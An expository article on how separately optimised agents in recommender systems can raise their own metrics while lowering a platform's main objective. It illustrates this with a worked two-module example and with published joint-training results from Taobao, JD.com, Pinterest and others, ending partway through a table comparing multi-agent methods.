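# Conflicting sub-goals among the agents of a recommender system, and their effect on its main objective

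## Main and auxiliary agents, and what it means for them to conflict

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each user sees from a catalogue too large to look through. The items might be videos on a streaming site, products in a shop or posts in a social feed. On large platforms, the work is usually shared among several components, called agents. Engineers train or tune each agent to raise its own measure, such as the number of likes or the clicks on one strip of a page. The operator judges the system as a whole by its main objective, a system-level quantity such as watch time or total sales. An agent can improve its own measure while reducing the main objective.

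*The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2026) is mostly about recommenders built from language models, but it also counts classical ranking models, rule-based controllers and constraint solvers as agents. For the question of conflict, a component counts as an agent if it observes something, chooses something, and has a measure that somebody wants it to raise.

### How a recommender works, and why operators divide it

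Google's online course for developers describes a common design with three steps. Candidate generation reduces the catalogue to a manageable subset, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A second model scores these candidates more carefully and selects the ten or so that the user will see. A re-ranking step then applies the remaining constraints, for instance by removing items the user has disliked or promoting fresh ones. One system may run several candidate generators in parallel, each nominating a different subset. These generators can be called "nominators", and the model that orders their candidates the "ranker". Engineers train the next version of each component on what users click, watch, skip or buy.

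Speed is the oldest reason for the division. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, reports more than 400,000 requests a second, with less than half a second to answer each. A model accurate enough to order ten videos well cannot score a whole catalogue in that time, so a faster model first narrows the catalogue and the more accurate one then orders the videos that remain.

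The organisation of work has the same effect. According to *OneTrans-V2* (2026), engineers who want to add a new user feature to such a cascade must implement, tune, validate and deploy it separately for every stage. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers at Google, likewise describes industrial systems in which separate teams index videos, summarise user histories and train models. Each team needs a metric that shows whether its latest change was an improvement, and the most readily available one usually measures only that team's part of the system.

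Users also give several kinds of feedback. They may like a short video, follow its creator, comment or watch for thirty seconds, and a video that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. Platforms commonly run parallel retrieval models, one trained for clicks and another for watch time, to keep the objectives separate. *MPFormer* (2025) calls this the industrial standard but criticises it because each added model requires more computation. Other operators make one component the main agent, which optimises the main objective, and add auxiliary agents, each of which optimises a secondary measure and passes its output to the main agent. In a short-video app, the main agent might optimise watch time and the auxiliary agents likes, follows and comments. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that auxiliary agents in this arrangement may work against the main objective.

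Language models have added a further reason. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders of this kind, contrasts a single agent that makes every decision with a group of agents that interact to produce the recommendation. In MACRec, one of the group designs that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, a manager hands out sub-tasks, analysts study the user and the items, a searcher runs queries, and a reflector criticises the manager's draft before the user sees it. The developer creates these agents by describing their roles in words. But when Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo compared a single model call with multi-agent pipelines on Amazon shopping data, the extra agents were useful mainly for users with very diverse histories.

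### State, action, reward, policy and critic

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each, and adjusts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The *state* is what the agent observes before it acts. For a recommender agent, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo include in the state the user, the context, the history of past interactions, the available candidates and the operator's constraints. An *action* might be to retrieve a set of items, to rank them or to ask the user a question.

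The *policy*, or actor, is the function that turns a state into an action. In the recommenders studied in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy is a language model that reads a user's recent items and generates sixteen candidates for the next one. A candidate earns a reward of 1 if it matches the item the user chose next.

Immediate reward is often a poor guide, since a misleading headline earns its click today and loses a reader next month. An agent can instead maximise a discounted sum of rewards,

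r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Nobody can observe this sum at the moment of choice, so many methods train a second function, the *critic*, to estimate it. The critic takes a state and an action and returns the total reward that it predicts will follow. Training then alternates between two adjustments. After each recorded step, the critic's estimate moves towards the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next step. The policy then moves towards actions that the critic rates highly.

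Each agent in a recommender can have its own policy and critic, and the critic predicts whatever reward the engineers chose for that agent. If they chose likes, even a perfect critic predicts only likes. More data and a larger model make such an agent better at collecting likes, but do not by themselves make it better at increasing watch time. Training several agents together adds a difficulty, because the clicks on one module depend on what the other modules show. When one agent changes its policy, another agent's critic, trained on last month's data, can be wrong about users who have not changed.

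### A definition of conflict

Number the agents from 1 to n. Agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others. The agent's own measure is rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) and the main objective is G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Both depend on what everybody does, and both are averages over many visits. A *cross-purpose change* is a switch by agent i from aᵢ to some other action aᵢ′, with the rest of the system held fixed, such that

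rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) > rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) and G(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) < G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The place to look for such changes is the arrangement that maximises G. No switch from there can raise G, and if an agent can raise its own measure by switching, the operator cannot expect the arrangement to last. An arrangement is an *equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own measure by switching alone. Agents that each learn from their own rewards may settle in an equilibrium, and the operator's loss is then the maximum value of G minus its value at that equilibrium.

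Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo distinguish agents that cooperate, agents that pursue their own interest, and agents with mixed motives. The definition above does not refer to motives. It compares each of rᵢ and G before and after a change, so it applies even to a ranking formula that contains no information about any other agent. A team can read a rise in rᵢ from its own logs, but it may need an A/B test to detect a fall in G. An A/B test is a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of the system.

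A secondary measure need not conflict with G. In *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, a survey of recommenders with several goals, Jannach (2022) notes that diversity typically competes with accuracy, but that making a playlist more musically coherent has in some cases also made its predictions more accurate. Auxiliary agents are worth having because of such cases, but whether a given agent helps or harms G has to be measured.

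### Two modules, a phone and a case

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss can arise when no component has a fault. A shop's page has two modules, A and B, and each shows one item. The operator wants clicks on the page as a whole, but each module is measured by the clicks on its own item. If both modules show the same phone, each gets half of the phone's clicks.

| A shows | B shows | A's clicks per visit | B's clicks per visit | Whole page (G) |
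|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| phone | phone | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| phone | case | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| case | phone | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Suppose the system starts with the best page, which shows a phone and, in module B, a case. If B switches to the phone, its clicks rise from 0.15 to 0.175, but the page's total falls from 0.45 to 0.35. This is a cross-purpose change because B gains 0.025 while the operator loses 0.10.

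Once both modules show the phone, neither gains by changing alone, since either would drop from 0.175 to 0.15 clicks by switching to the case. Two phones are therefore an equilibrium. They are the only one if a page with two cases, which the table omits, draws fewer than 0.60 clicks in total, a safe assumption since a phone alone draws 0.30. A module whose neighbour shows a case then also does better with the phone, so the phone is the better choice whatever the other module shows. The page stays at 0.35 clicks, more than a fifth below what it could draw.

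The outcome is also Pareto-optimal for the two modules: no other single page raises one module's clicks without lowering the other's. Moving from two phones to a phone and a case lowers the clicks of whichever module gives up its phone by 0.025. The two teams might compare results and agree that the page is poor, but neither would volunteer to make the change. They could take turns showing the case, which would give each an average of 0.225, or one could compensate the other. Both solutions need something beyond the two measures, such as an agreement or an operator who imposes one.

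The result also depends on how the operator credits clicks. If the case module received 0.20 of the 0.45 instead of 0.15, a module next to a phone would earn more by showing the case, and the conflict would disappear even though users behaved as before. A reward equal to what each item adds to the page (0.05 for a second phone, 0.15 for the case) would also remove the conflict.

### Three sources of conflict

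In the example, G is the sum of the modules' clicks. When B switches to the phone, its own clicks rise by 0.025 and A's fall by 0.125, so G falls by 0.10. The fall in A's clicks is an *externality*, an effect of one agent's choice on results that its own measure does not count. When the agents' measures sum to G, a change that raises one agent's measure lowers G exactly when it reduces the other agents' total by more than that agent gains.

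The stages of a cascade affect one another too. A ranker can only display what the nominators pass on, and a nominator's good candidates are of little use if the ranker fails to rank them highly. Yet operators generally train the stages separately. *UniRec* (2026) formulates the usual practice as separate optimisation problems, one for the model that narrows down the candidates and one for the model that ranks the rest, each with its own local objective. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025) argues that such training overlooks the interaction between stages and so aligns poorly with the system's objective. It adds that the local targets are often stricter than the joint task requires, since a stage may be trained to put every pair of items in the right order when the cascade as a whole only has to let the relevant items through.

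A second source of conflict requires only one agent. Operators often cannot reward the main objective directly, because it is slow or hard to observe. YouTube says one goal of its recommendation system is to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction, which no log file records. Netflix tracks the share of customers who stay, but Jannach reports that changes in that figure are hard to trace to changes in the recommender, partly because retention is already high and a test needs a very large sample. Engineers therefore train on a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure immediately and hope will move with G.

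Optimising a proxy may not serve the main objective. In 2011 YouTube optimised for clicks and views. A YouTube representative named Alves conceded in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work* that this could indirectly encourage sensational titles that left viewers unsatisfied. Replacing the proxy can create a different problem. According to *记分*, the scoring page of Google's developer course, a system that optimises clicks may recommend click-bait, and one that optimises watch time may recommend very long videos, although several short views can be as good as one long one. Jannach gives a hotel-booking example in which recommending discounted rooms raises bookings in the short term but may be bad for profit.

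Finally, agents can compete for a *shared resource*, such as places on a page, computing time or the user's attention. Suppose the shop gives its last place to whichever module submits the higher score. The scoring page of Google's course advises against ranking items this way, because different nominators may not score on comparable scales. A module whose scores happen to run high would take the place from a module with a better item, and a team that noticed this could win places by inflating its scores. Similarly, if the whole answer has to arrive within half a second, any time one team uses to run a larger model is unavailable to the other stages.

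Competition for a resource is strictly a kind of externality, since the agent that takes the place deprives another of it. The distinction is still useful because the problems need different remedies. To tell them apart, one can ask what would make the problem go away. A bad proxy misleads an agent even when no other agent shares the page, so the operator has to change the measure. The second phone does no harm if module A is removed, and the remedy is to make module B's reward reflect its effect on module A. Competition for one free place ends when there are two, and if the operator doesn't add a place, it can ration the places or put a price on them.

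Real systems mix the three. OneRec reports that stages conflict even when their objectives are similar, because their models differ in structure and size. Such stages may nominally share an objective, but the smaller model estimates it less accurately, so its scores are a poorer proxy for it.

### Harm to another agent, and main objectives that are compromises

An agent can lower a neighbour's measure without harming the system, as the first two rows of the table show. Module A earns 0.30 when module B is empty. Filling B with a second phone cuts A to 0.175, so A's team sees its clicks fall by more than 40 per cent, but the total for the page rises to 0.35. The second phone is therefore better than an empty space, although showing the case instead would have earned 0.10 more. A complaint from one team is weak evidence about G, and any claim of harm depends on what the system would otherwise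 have shown.

Cases where G is itself a weighted compromise are harder to settle. For example, the social network X scores posts for its "For You" feed by predicting how likely the user is to engage with each post in several ways, then taking a weighted combination of those predictions. The company released these weights in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report on the release, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like.

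Suppose that score is the main objective, and an agent responsible for likes makes a change that raises the probability of a like by 3 percentage points and lowers the probability of a copied link by 0.1 percentage points. With weights of 1 for likes and 40 for copied links, the score changes by 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, so the change is a cross-purpose one. If the company had set the second weight at 20, the same change would have raised the score by 0.01. A fall in copied links alone therefore does not establish a conflict with G, because the effect on the score depends on the weights the operator chooses.

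That choice involves more than one party. On the hotel platform that Jannach describes, travellers may want a cheap, central room, owners want to appear to as many suitable guests as possible, and the platform earns a commission that grows with the price. An agent that serves the owners will sometimes cost the platform commission. This is a conflict if G is this month's commission, but may not be one if G includes keeping the owners on the platform. Kuaishou's engineers count hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform, and concede that nobody has clearly defined which objectives correspond to a good recommendation. Until an operator fixes the weights, there is no single G for an agent to harm, though one can still measure how each agent affects the other agents' goals.

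## Two search engines on Taobao that were tuned separately

Some operators do settle on a single main objective. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, engineers judged two search engines by gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total price of the goods customers buy. In *Learning to Collaborate*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2018) changed how each engine ranked products and measured the effect on both engines and on their combined GMV.

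Main search, the search box on Taobao's entrance page, ranked products from all shops. More than 100 million customers used it each day. In-shop search ranked the products of one shop for customers already on that shop's page, and more than 50 million used it each day. Customers moved between the two. For example, someone who found a dress in main search might enter the shop to see similar ones, then return to main search if the shop had too few. In the logs of millions of users, 25.46% of shopping behaviour switched from main search to in-shop search and 9.12% switched back.

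### Two sets of ranking weights

Each engine scored a product by multiplying each of the product's features by a weight and adding up the results. It changed a ranking by changing the weights. Main search used seven features, including the predicted click-through rate (the probability that a customer who sees the product clicks on it), the average customer rating and the popularity of the shop. In-shop search used three, including sales volume and whether the product was a new arrival.

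Taobao's production system used a small neural network for each engine to set the weights, instead of having engineers set them by hand. The networks learned from whether customers clicked or bought the products they saw. Each network used only data from its own engine, so main search got no credit for sending a customer into a shop where she then bought something.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger with two snack sellers on a long beach. Each moves towards the middle to win customers from the other, until people at the far ends have no seller within reach. The analogy only partly fits the search engines, because the sellers only compete for customers, whereas main search also sends customers to in-shop search. Feng and colleagues mention a more direct rivalry on a large shopping platform, where raising the click-through rate of product search lowered that of search advertising, but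 they give no figures.

### What separate tuning cost

The A/B test ran for seven days with 3% of users in the test group. It compared four configurations with a baseline in which both engines used hand-set weights. The table gives the average change in GMV against that baseline.

| Weights in main search | Weights in in-shop search | Main-search GMV | In-shop GMV | Total GMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
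| hand-set | learned separately | +0.03% | +2.05% | +0.66% |
| learned separately | hand-set | +5.02% | −1.17% | +3.09% |
| learned separately | learned separately | +5.00% | +0.87% | +3.72% |
| learned jointly | learned jointly | +5.43% | +2.57% | +4.54% |

When only main search used learned weights, its own GMV rose by 5.02% and in-shop GMV fell by 1.17%. Feng and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but in-shop GMV was below the baseline on all seven days, by 0.86% to 1.49%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Using learned weights only for in-shop search left main-search GMV almost unchanged.

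The size of each engine follows from these figures. If w is main search's share of the combined GMV under the baseline, then

5.02w − 1.17(1 − w) = 3.09,

which gives w = 4.26 / 6.19, or about 69%. The other three rows give the same share. The improvement in main search therefore added 0.69 × 5.02 = 3.46 percentage points to the total, and the in-shop loss took away 0.31 × 1.17 = 0.36 points, about a tenth of the gain. Total GMV would have fallen only if in-shop GMV had dropped by more than about 11%.

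The new main-search weights raised G, so they were not a cross-purpose change. Their externality reduced the gain but did not turn it into a loss. If Taobao had rejected every change that harmed another engine, it would have given up a 3.09% increase in GMV.

Learning both sets of weights separately raised the total by 3.72%. In-shop search gained 0.87%, compared with 2.05% when main search kept its hand-set weights. The learned main-search weights thus lowered in-shop search's result by about 1.2 percentage points, whether in-shop search used learned or hand-set weights.

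Joint training raised the total by 4.54%, 0.82 points more than separate training. It was ahead on every day of the test, by 0.58 to 0.98 points. In-shop search contributed about 0.53 points of the difference and main search about 0.30. Sales rose through both engines, so neither team had to accept a loss to raise the total, whereas one module had to give up clicks in the earlier example of the page with two phones.

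Separate learning can do more harm when agents compete directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 test in another part of Alibaba's business, where automated agents bid on behalf of advertisers in sponsored search. An agent trained on its own raised purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35.04% for ten advertisers whose keywords did not overlap. Across a thousand competing advertisers, the same method produced a gain of 6.29%. When each agent's reward also included all advertisers' total purchases, the gain was 13.01%. The 35.04% gain comes from a much smaller and easier group, so comparing 6.29% with 13.01% is more informative.

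### A shared critic, private policies and a message

The joint method is called MA-RDPG, short for Multi-Agent Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient. It gives each engine a private policy, trains both policies with one critic, and carries information between them in a learned message. A visit proceeds in four steps:

1. A customer sends a request to one engine, say main search. The engine receives 52 numbers that describe the customer (such as age and purchasing power), the products she has clicked and the type of request. It also receives a message, which consists of ten more numbers.
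2. The engine's policy, a small neural network, turns these inputs into ranking weights. The engine then ranks the products with them.
3. The customer's response determines a reward.
4. A recurrent neural network, which processes events in order and keeps a running summary of them, combines the old message with the engine's observation and chosen weights. The result is a new message, which goes to whichever engine the customer uses next.

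Nobody specifies what the ten numbers mean. Training adjusts the recurrent network so that the critic predicts rewards more accurately and the policies can choose actions that the critic scores higher. In-shop search can therefore respond to what the customer did in main search, even though its own observation might not include that information.

The critic predicts the total future reward from both engines. It learns by the rule described earlier, with the discount γ set to 0.9, but the next step can belong to either engine. If a customer moves from main search into a shop, the value of the main-search ranking that led her there includes the value of what happens in the shop.

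Suppose, with invented numbers, that one main-search ranking leads a customer to buy a 150-yuan dress at once. Another leads her to click on a dress, for a reward of 1, and then buy a 200-yuan dress through in-shop search. If the main-search engine counts only its own rewards, the first ranking is worth 150 and the second is worth 1. The shared critic also counts the in-shop purchase, so it values the second ranking at 1 + 0.9 × 200 = 181, more than the first. If the customer buys in the shop only half the time, the second ranking is worth 91 and the first is better. The critic therefore has to learn how often shop visits end in a purchase, and for which customers.

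If a little more weight on shop popularity would raise the critic's predicted total, the main-search policy learns to give that feature more weight in similar situations. Shop popularity had been a weak feature under separate learning, but the jointly trained policy gave it the second-largest weight in main search, behind predicted click-through rate. Feng and colleagues also simulated a customer who had clicked on expensive skirts and then searched for "dress". The jointly trained engine showed her more expensive dresses with fewer past sales, more of them from branded shops that she was likely to enter.

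A shared critic is easier to train here than in many other systems because a customer uses only one engine at a time, so the critic has to assess only one action per step. *MaRCA* (2025), which uses multi-agent learning to allocate computing power in recommenders, objects to centralised critics because they generally have to model every combination of the agents' actions and process the state of the whole system. The number of these combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The message also depends on the engines taking turns, so agents that act at the same time and cannot exchange messages need a different arrangement.

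### The reward as a proxy

MA-RDPG trained on a reward that included more than GMV. A purchase earned a reward equal to the product's price, and a click earned +1. If the customer neither clicked nor bought, the reward was −1, and if she left the page without buying anything, it was −5. The additional terms provide feedback on the many visits without a purchase, but they also make the reward a proxy for GMV. A customer who clicks twenty times and leaves without buying produces a total reward of +15 before discounting but adds nothing to GMV.

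The price term gives the policies a strong incentive to favour expensive goods, as the simulated search for a dress suggests, because one purchase at 200 yuan counts as much as 200 clicks. GMV also doesn't measure profit, and a seven-day total doesn't measure whether customers were satisfied with what they bought or came back a month later.

The measured total is also limited to the two search engines. Taobao also sold goods through recommendations and earned money from advertising. If main search drew customers away from those services, the loss would not appear in the 4.54%. Feng and colleagues' remark about search advertising gives some reason to check for such a loss.

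### What the test cannot separate

The 0.82-point advantage of joint training is the combined effect of several changes, which Feng and colleagues did not test individually. The separately trained networks learned to predict clicks and purchases one product at a time. The jointly trained ones were trained toward a shared goal, received a message about the customer's history, took prices into account and used reinforcement learning to account for more than the next response.

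Two further configurations would have helped. In one, each engine would use reinforcement learning but receive only its own rewards, to isolate the effect of the shared goal. In the other, the engines would share a critic but exchange no messages, to isolate the effect of the information they exchange.

Feng and colleagues attribute the in-shop improvement to the message because far more traffic flows from main search to in-shop search than the other way. But the heavier weight on shop popularity may have led main search to send in-shop search more customers, or customers who were more likely to buy, which would have raised in-shop GMV even without a message.

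Better learning may be a third factor. Main-search GMV rose by 5.43% under joint training and by 5.00% under separate training. In the first row of the table, a change to the in-shop weights had almost no effect on main search, so better behaviour by in-shop search probably does not explain the extra 0.43 points. More likely, the separately trained network did not find the weights that would maximise main search's own GMV. Some of the loss that appears to come from conflict may therefore come from a weaker learning method.

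### Successive pages at JD.com

*Whole-Chain Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to recommendations on the shopping platform JD.com. In its system, DeepChain, first described in 2019, one agent chooses products for the entrance page and another for the item detail page, which a customer reaches by clicking on a product. Both agents receive the customer's earlier clicks and purchases, and a global critic estimates the future reward of the whole session.

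DeepChain differs from MA-RDPG in how it trains the critic. It first learns to predict how likely a customer is to click, skip the product or leave. The critic's training target is then an average over these three outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the one outcome in the log. Zhao and colleagues argue that methods without such a model of the customer, including MA-RDPG, need more data and learn less accurately from logs in which skips greatly outnumber clicks.

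The agents were trained on 80% of 500,000 sessions from December 2018 and tested on the rest. In the test, each agent reordered the products a customer had seen and was scored by mean average precision, which measures how near the top it placed the products the customer had clicked. Agents trained separately by reinforcement learning scored 0.117 on the entrance page. A joint method with a centralised critic but no model of the customer scored 0.121, and DeepChain scored 0.126. On the detail page, the same three methods scored 0.090, 0.093 and 0.096.

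The increase from 0.117 to 0.121 comes closer than the Taobao test to isolating the effect of joint training, because both methods use reinforcement learning. But the joint method also trained on data from both pages, so the goal and the information still changed together. The test also scored each page on its own clicks, so it could not show whether one page gained at the other's expense.

Zhao and colleagues measured the reward of whole sessions in what they call an online test, but a neural network trained on past behaviour simulated the customers. In this test, DeepChain received more reward than a version in which one agent served both pages. The reward was 1 for a click, 0 for a skip and −2 for leaving, so the result concerns clicks and doesn't directly show an effect on GMV. It is weaker evidence than a week of purchases by real Taobao customers.

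### Joint ranking in 2025 and 2026

These systems belong to an earlier generation. MA-RDPG's policy networks had 32 units in each hidden layer, while *OxygenREC* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested recommendation models with up to 3 billion parameters for JD.com. Recent work still aims to credit one part of a platform for what happens in another, but often replaces the shared critic with simpler predictions.

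*STCRank* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does this for Kuaishou's shopping service. Wenwu Ou worked on both *STCRank* and MA-RDPG. A click on the service's homepage opens a product, and the customer can then swipe down through a feed of similar ones. For each product, the homepage ranker adds the predicted probability of an immediate purchase to the predicted probability that the customer will click, swipe into the feed and buy something there. Ordinary supervised models predict both probabilities from logs.

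In an A/B test, this addition raised purchases in the feed by 2.66%. Xia and colleagues do not report its effect on homepage purchases, so some of the gain may have been purchases that moved from the homepage to the feed. With the whole set of changes, which also included new objectives within the feed, purchases across both stages rose by 1.55%, which is better evidence that the platform gained.

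Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has come closer to the comparison that the Taobao test lacked. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) added predictions of later saves, downloads and similar actions to the rankers for the home feed, search, related images and notifications. The later actions could occur anywhere on the platform, and those closer to the original recommendation counted for more. Outside the home feed, the control rankers predicted only immediate engagement and the test rankers also predicted later actions, so the main difference was the objective. Sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.15% in the related-images test and 0.14% in the notifications test, and the share of searches that led to such an action rose by 0.25%. These effects are small, but Wang and colleagues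 report that they are statistically significant.

A longer view did not prevent every conflict. Wang and colleagues also penalised images that users opened for less than a second. The first version improved the home feed's overall results but reduced engagement on other parts of Pinterest, and less active users returned less often. The engineers found that a quick look meant different things for different users, so they lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users and retuned the penalty's weight. In a month-long test, the revised version raised total time on the platform by 0.35%.

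Other teams remove the separate agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), also from Pinterest, discusses MA-RDPG but uses a single agent to set all the weights in the formula that ranks ads. At JD.com, Hao and colleagues train one model for six places in the app, from the homepage to the checkout. Zhao and colleagues had found that a single agent did worse than two, but the new model receives an explicit signal of which place it is serving. In offline tests, it predicted customers' choices in all six places better than separately adapted models did.

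Live tests at JD.com raised GMV by between 1.46% and 11.80%, depending on the part of the platform. Hao and colleagues give no figure for the platform as a whole, although customers move from the homepage to the feeds and then to the checkout. A similar breakdown for Taobao would have shown main search gaining 5.02% in 2018, but it would have shown the harm to in-shop search only if someone had measured that engine in the same test.

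After merging several rankers into one, engineers still have to decide what it should favour. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (Kurovski, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing four ranking models at the delivery company Wolt with one system. Wolt wants customers to try new shops and restaurants, but many of them open the app to reorder from a familiar one. These might have been competing goals for separate agents, but in the single system the engineers balanced them through training weights. When they gave first orders more weight, the system became better at predicting them offline and worse at predicting reorders in five of six countries. The overall share of visits that led to orders did not change measurably.

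*UGR* (2026) reports a test of a unified ranking model in Taobao's "Guess You Like" recommendations, run on at least 5% of traffic for more than 14 days. GMV rose by 2.10%. The engineers also used two advertising measures as guardrails, which must stay within set limits whatever else a new version improves. One rose by 0.08% and the other fell by 0.93%, both within the limits.

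## Modules on one page that recommend the same things

A Taobao customer uses one search engine at a time, so main search can pass a message to in-shop search before she gets there. The modules on a single page, however, have to choose their products at the same time. He, An and colleagues (2020) studied such modules on Taobao in *Learning to Collaborate in Multi-Module Recommendation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning without Communication*.

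One of the pages they describe has three modules: daily hot deals, flash sales and top products. Each draws on its own pool of products. The top-products pool contains the best sellers of the past few days, and the flash-sales pool contains products that qualified shops have discounted. A popular phone at a reduced price can belong to several pools. Because a different team ranks each module, all three can recommend phones, as they do in the screenshot that He and colleagues print. On another page, two modules recommend an Apple Pencil.

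Each module has room for only three products, so a repeated phone takes a place another product could have had. He and colleagues do not report how often this happens or how many clicks are lost as a result. Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Content Ranking Optimization*, describe a related problem at Amazon, where one optimiser may rank the ordinary search results and another the sponsored ones. Maximising revenue at the top of the page may then reduce revenue further down.

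*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) reports how often recommendations repeat in Taobao's homepage feed. Three evaluators judged the recommendations for 500 active users, and a verdict counted only if all three agreed. The repetition rate was 37.1% under the existing system and 36.2% under a new one based on language models. In the first four places, it fell from 27.7% to 25.3%. The feed is a single list, so products can repeat even without competing modules. Advertisements contributed to the repetition, since the overall improvement grew from 0.88 to 1.57 percentage points when the evaluators left them out.

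### Signals instead of messages

He et al. ruled out having the modules send each other messages because each team on the platform deploys its own ranking strategy, all the strategies run in real time, and the modules have no channel between them. Instead, they took an idea from game theory for coordinating modules that cannot see each other's choices.

In a *correlated equilibrium*, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each agent receives a private signal that recommends an action, and no agent can gain by ignoring its signal as long as the others follow theirs. The standard example is a traffic light, which coordinates drivers who never speak to each other. Each driver knows that the cross traffic has the opposite signal and will follow it, so she does better to stop on red and go on green.

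In symbols, let p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) be the probability that the others receive the recommendations a₋ᵢ when agent i is told to play aᵢ. The signals form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the others' possible actions. Every equilibrium in the earlier sense also meets this condition, since the signal can simply recommend it every time.

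Signals help when several arrangements are stable and the agents need to settle on the same one. They would not help on the page with the phone and the case, because a module told to show the case would still earn more by showing the phone.

### How MASSA chooses products

The method is called MASSA, for Multi-Agent Soft Signal-Actor. When a customer opens the page, a neural network called the signal network reads her data, including her age, gender, address and the last 50 products she clicked. It then generates a signal of 64 numbers for each module, drawing each number at random from its own bell curve, whose mean and spread the network sets.

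Each module's policy receives the customer's data and the module's own signal, and returns 118 weights, one for each number in a product's description. The module scores each product by the weighted sum of these numbers, as the two search engines did, and puts the three highest-scoring products on the page. No module receives another's signal, weights or products.

During training, each module also has a critic, which receives the customer's data and the weights that every module chose. The critic can use all of this because the platform collects the records after the customer has left. The live page uses only the signal network and the policies. Researchers call this arrangement *centralised training with decentralised execution* because the agents learn from shared information that they don't have when they act.

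A critic that receives both modules' rankings gives estimates that stay usable when one module changes its policy. If the hot-deals module starts to show more phones and clicks on phones in the flash-sales module fall, the critic can learn that phones get fewer clicks when both modules show them. The flash-sales policy still doesn't receive the current hot-deals ranking, so it has to rely on what the hot-deals module usually shows to similar customers.

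MASSA also adds a small bonus (with weight 0.01) for the *entropy* of its signals, which measures how widely their distribution spreads its probability. The bonus is there so that the signal network doesn't settle too early on a narrow set of signals. The policies have an entropy bonus too, but with that alone, each module would explore separately. He and colleagues want varying signals to move the modules together, towards pages that neither would find by changing alone.

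A traffic light gives drivers coordinated signals, but MASSA draws each module's signal separately, so for a given customer, one module's signal carries no information about the other's. If two modules decided by separate fair coin tosses whether to show a phone, a quarter of pages would have two phones and another quarter none. The network can instead learn a fixed division, such as leaving phones to the hot deals module for a certain kind of customer. But the policies see the same customer data and could in principle learn that division without a signal. Correlated equilibrium inspired the method, but He and colleagues do not check whether a module would gain by ignoring its signal, so they have not shown that MASSA reaches one.

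### Whose clicks the critics count

The stated objective is the total discounted reward of the whole platform, summed over all modules. However, the critic of module i learns by the usual rule, with γ set to 0.99, from a training target whose only reward is the module's own, rᵢ. An earlier equation omits the index i, but the training target includes it. Each policy then trains on its own critic's estimates.

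Each critic therefore takes every module's action as input but evaluates those actions only by one module's clicks. If showing a phone gains the flash sales module one click but loses the hot deals module two, training can reinforce that choice even though the two modules together lose a click.

The signal network might correct the problem, since its objective is the average of all the critics' estimates, which would include the loss to hot deals. In the printed formula, however, only module i's action responds to the current signal when critic i makes its estimate, and the other modules' actions come from stored records. The formula therefore omits the effect of one module's signal on another module's clicks. If the program follows the formula, neither the policies nor the signals are directly penalised for harming other modules. Letting every signal affect every critic's estimate would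 include that effect.

MASSA can still reduce repetition when it hurts the module that repeats. If showing a second phone earns the flash-sales module fewer clicks than showing a kettle would, the module can learn from its own critic alone to show the kettle. When repetition helps the module but hurts the page as a whole, the reward has to change. *Closing the Loop* (2025), on coordinating stock and recommendations, takes this approach by training the agent that reorders goods and the agent that recommends them on the same global reward.

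### A test on old pages

He and colleagues trained MASSA on about 1.5 million Taobao records from 14 days in March 2020 and tested it on about 200,000 records from three more days. Each page had two modules, and each record listed the ten products recommended in each module and the customer's clicks. In the first test, each method reordered the ten products and was scored on how near the top it placed the clicked ones. The table gives the precision of some of the methods, which is the share of top-ranked products that the customer had clicked.

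| Method | How it trains the modules | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | one critic for a shared reward | 0.165 | 0.039 | 0.204 |
| L2R | separately, by predicting clicks | 0.193 | 0.047 | 0.240 |
| DDPG | separately, by reinforcement learning | 0.211 | 0.046 | 0.257 |
| COM | together, with messages | 0.216 | 0.042 | 0.258 |
| MADDPG | critics see all actions | 0.227 | 0.047 | 0.274 |
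| MASAC | MADDPG plus entropy for the policies | 0.367 | 0.055 | 0.422 |
| QMIX | splits a shared reward into contributions | 0.396 | 0.056 | 0.452 |
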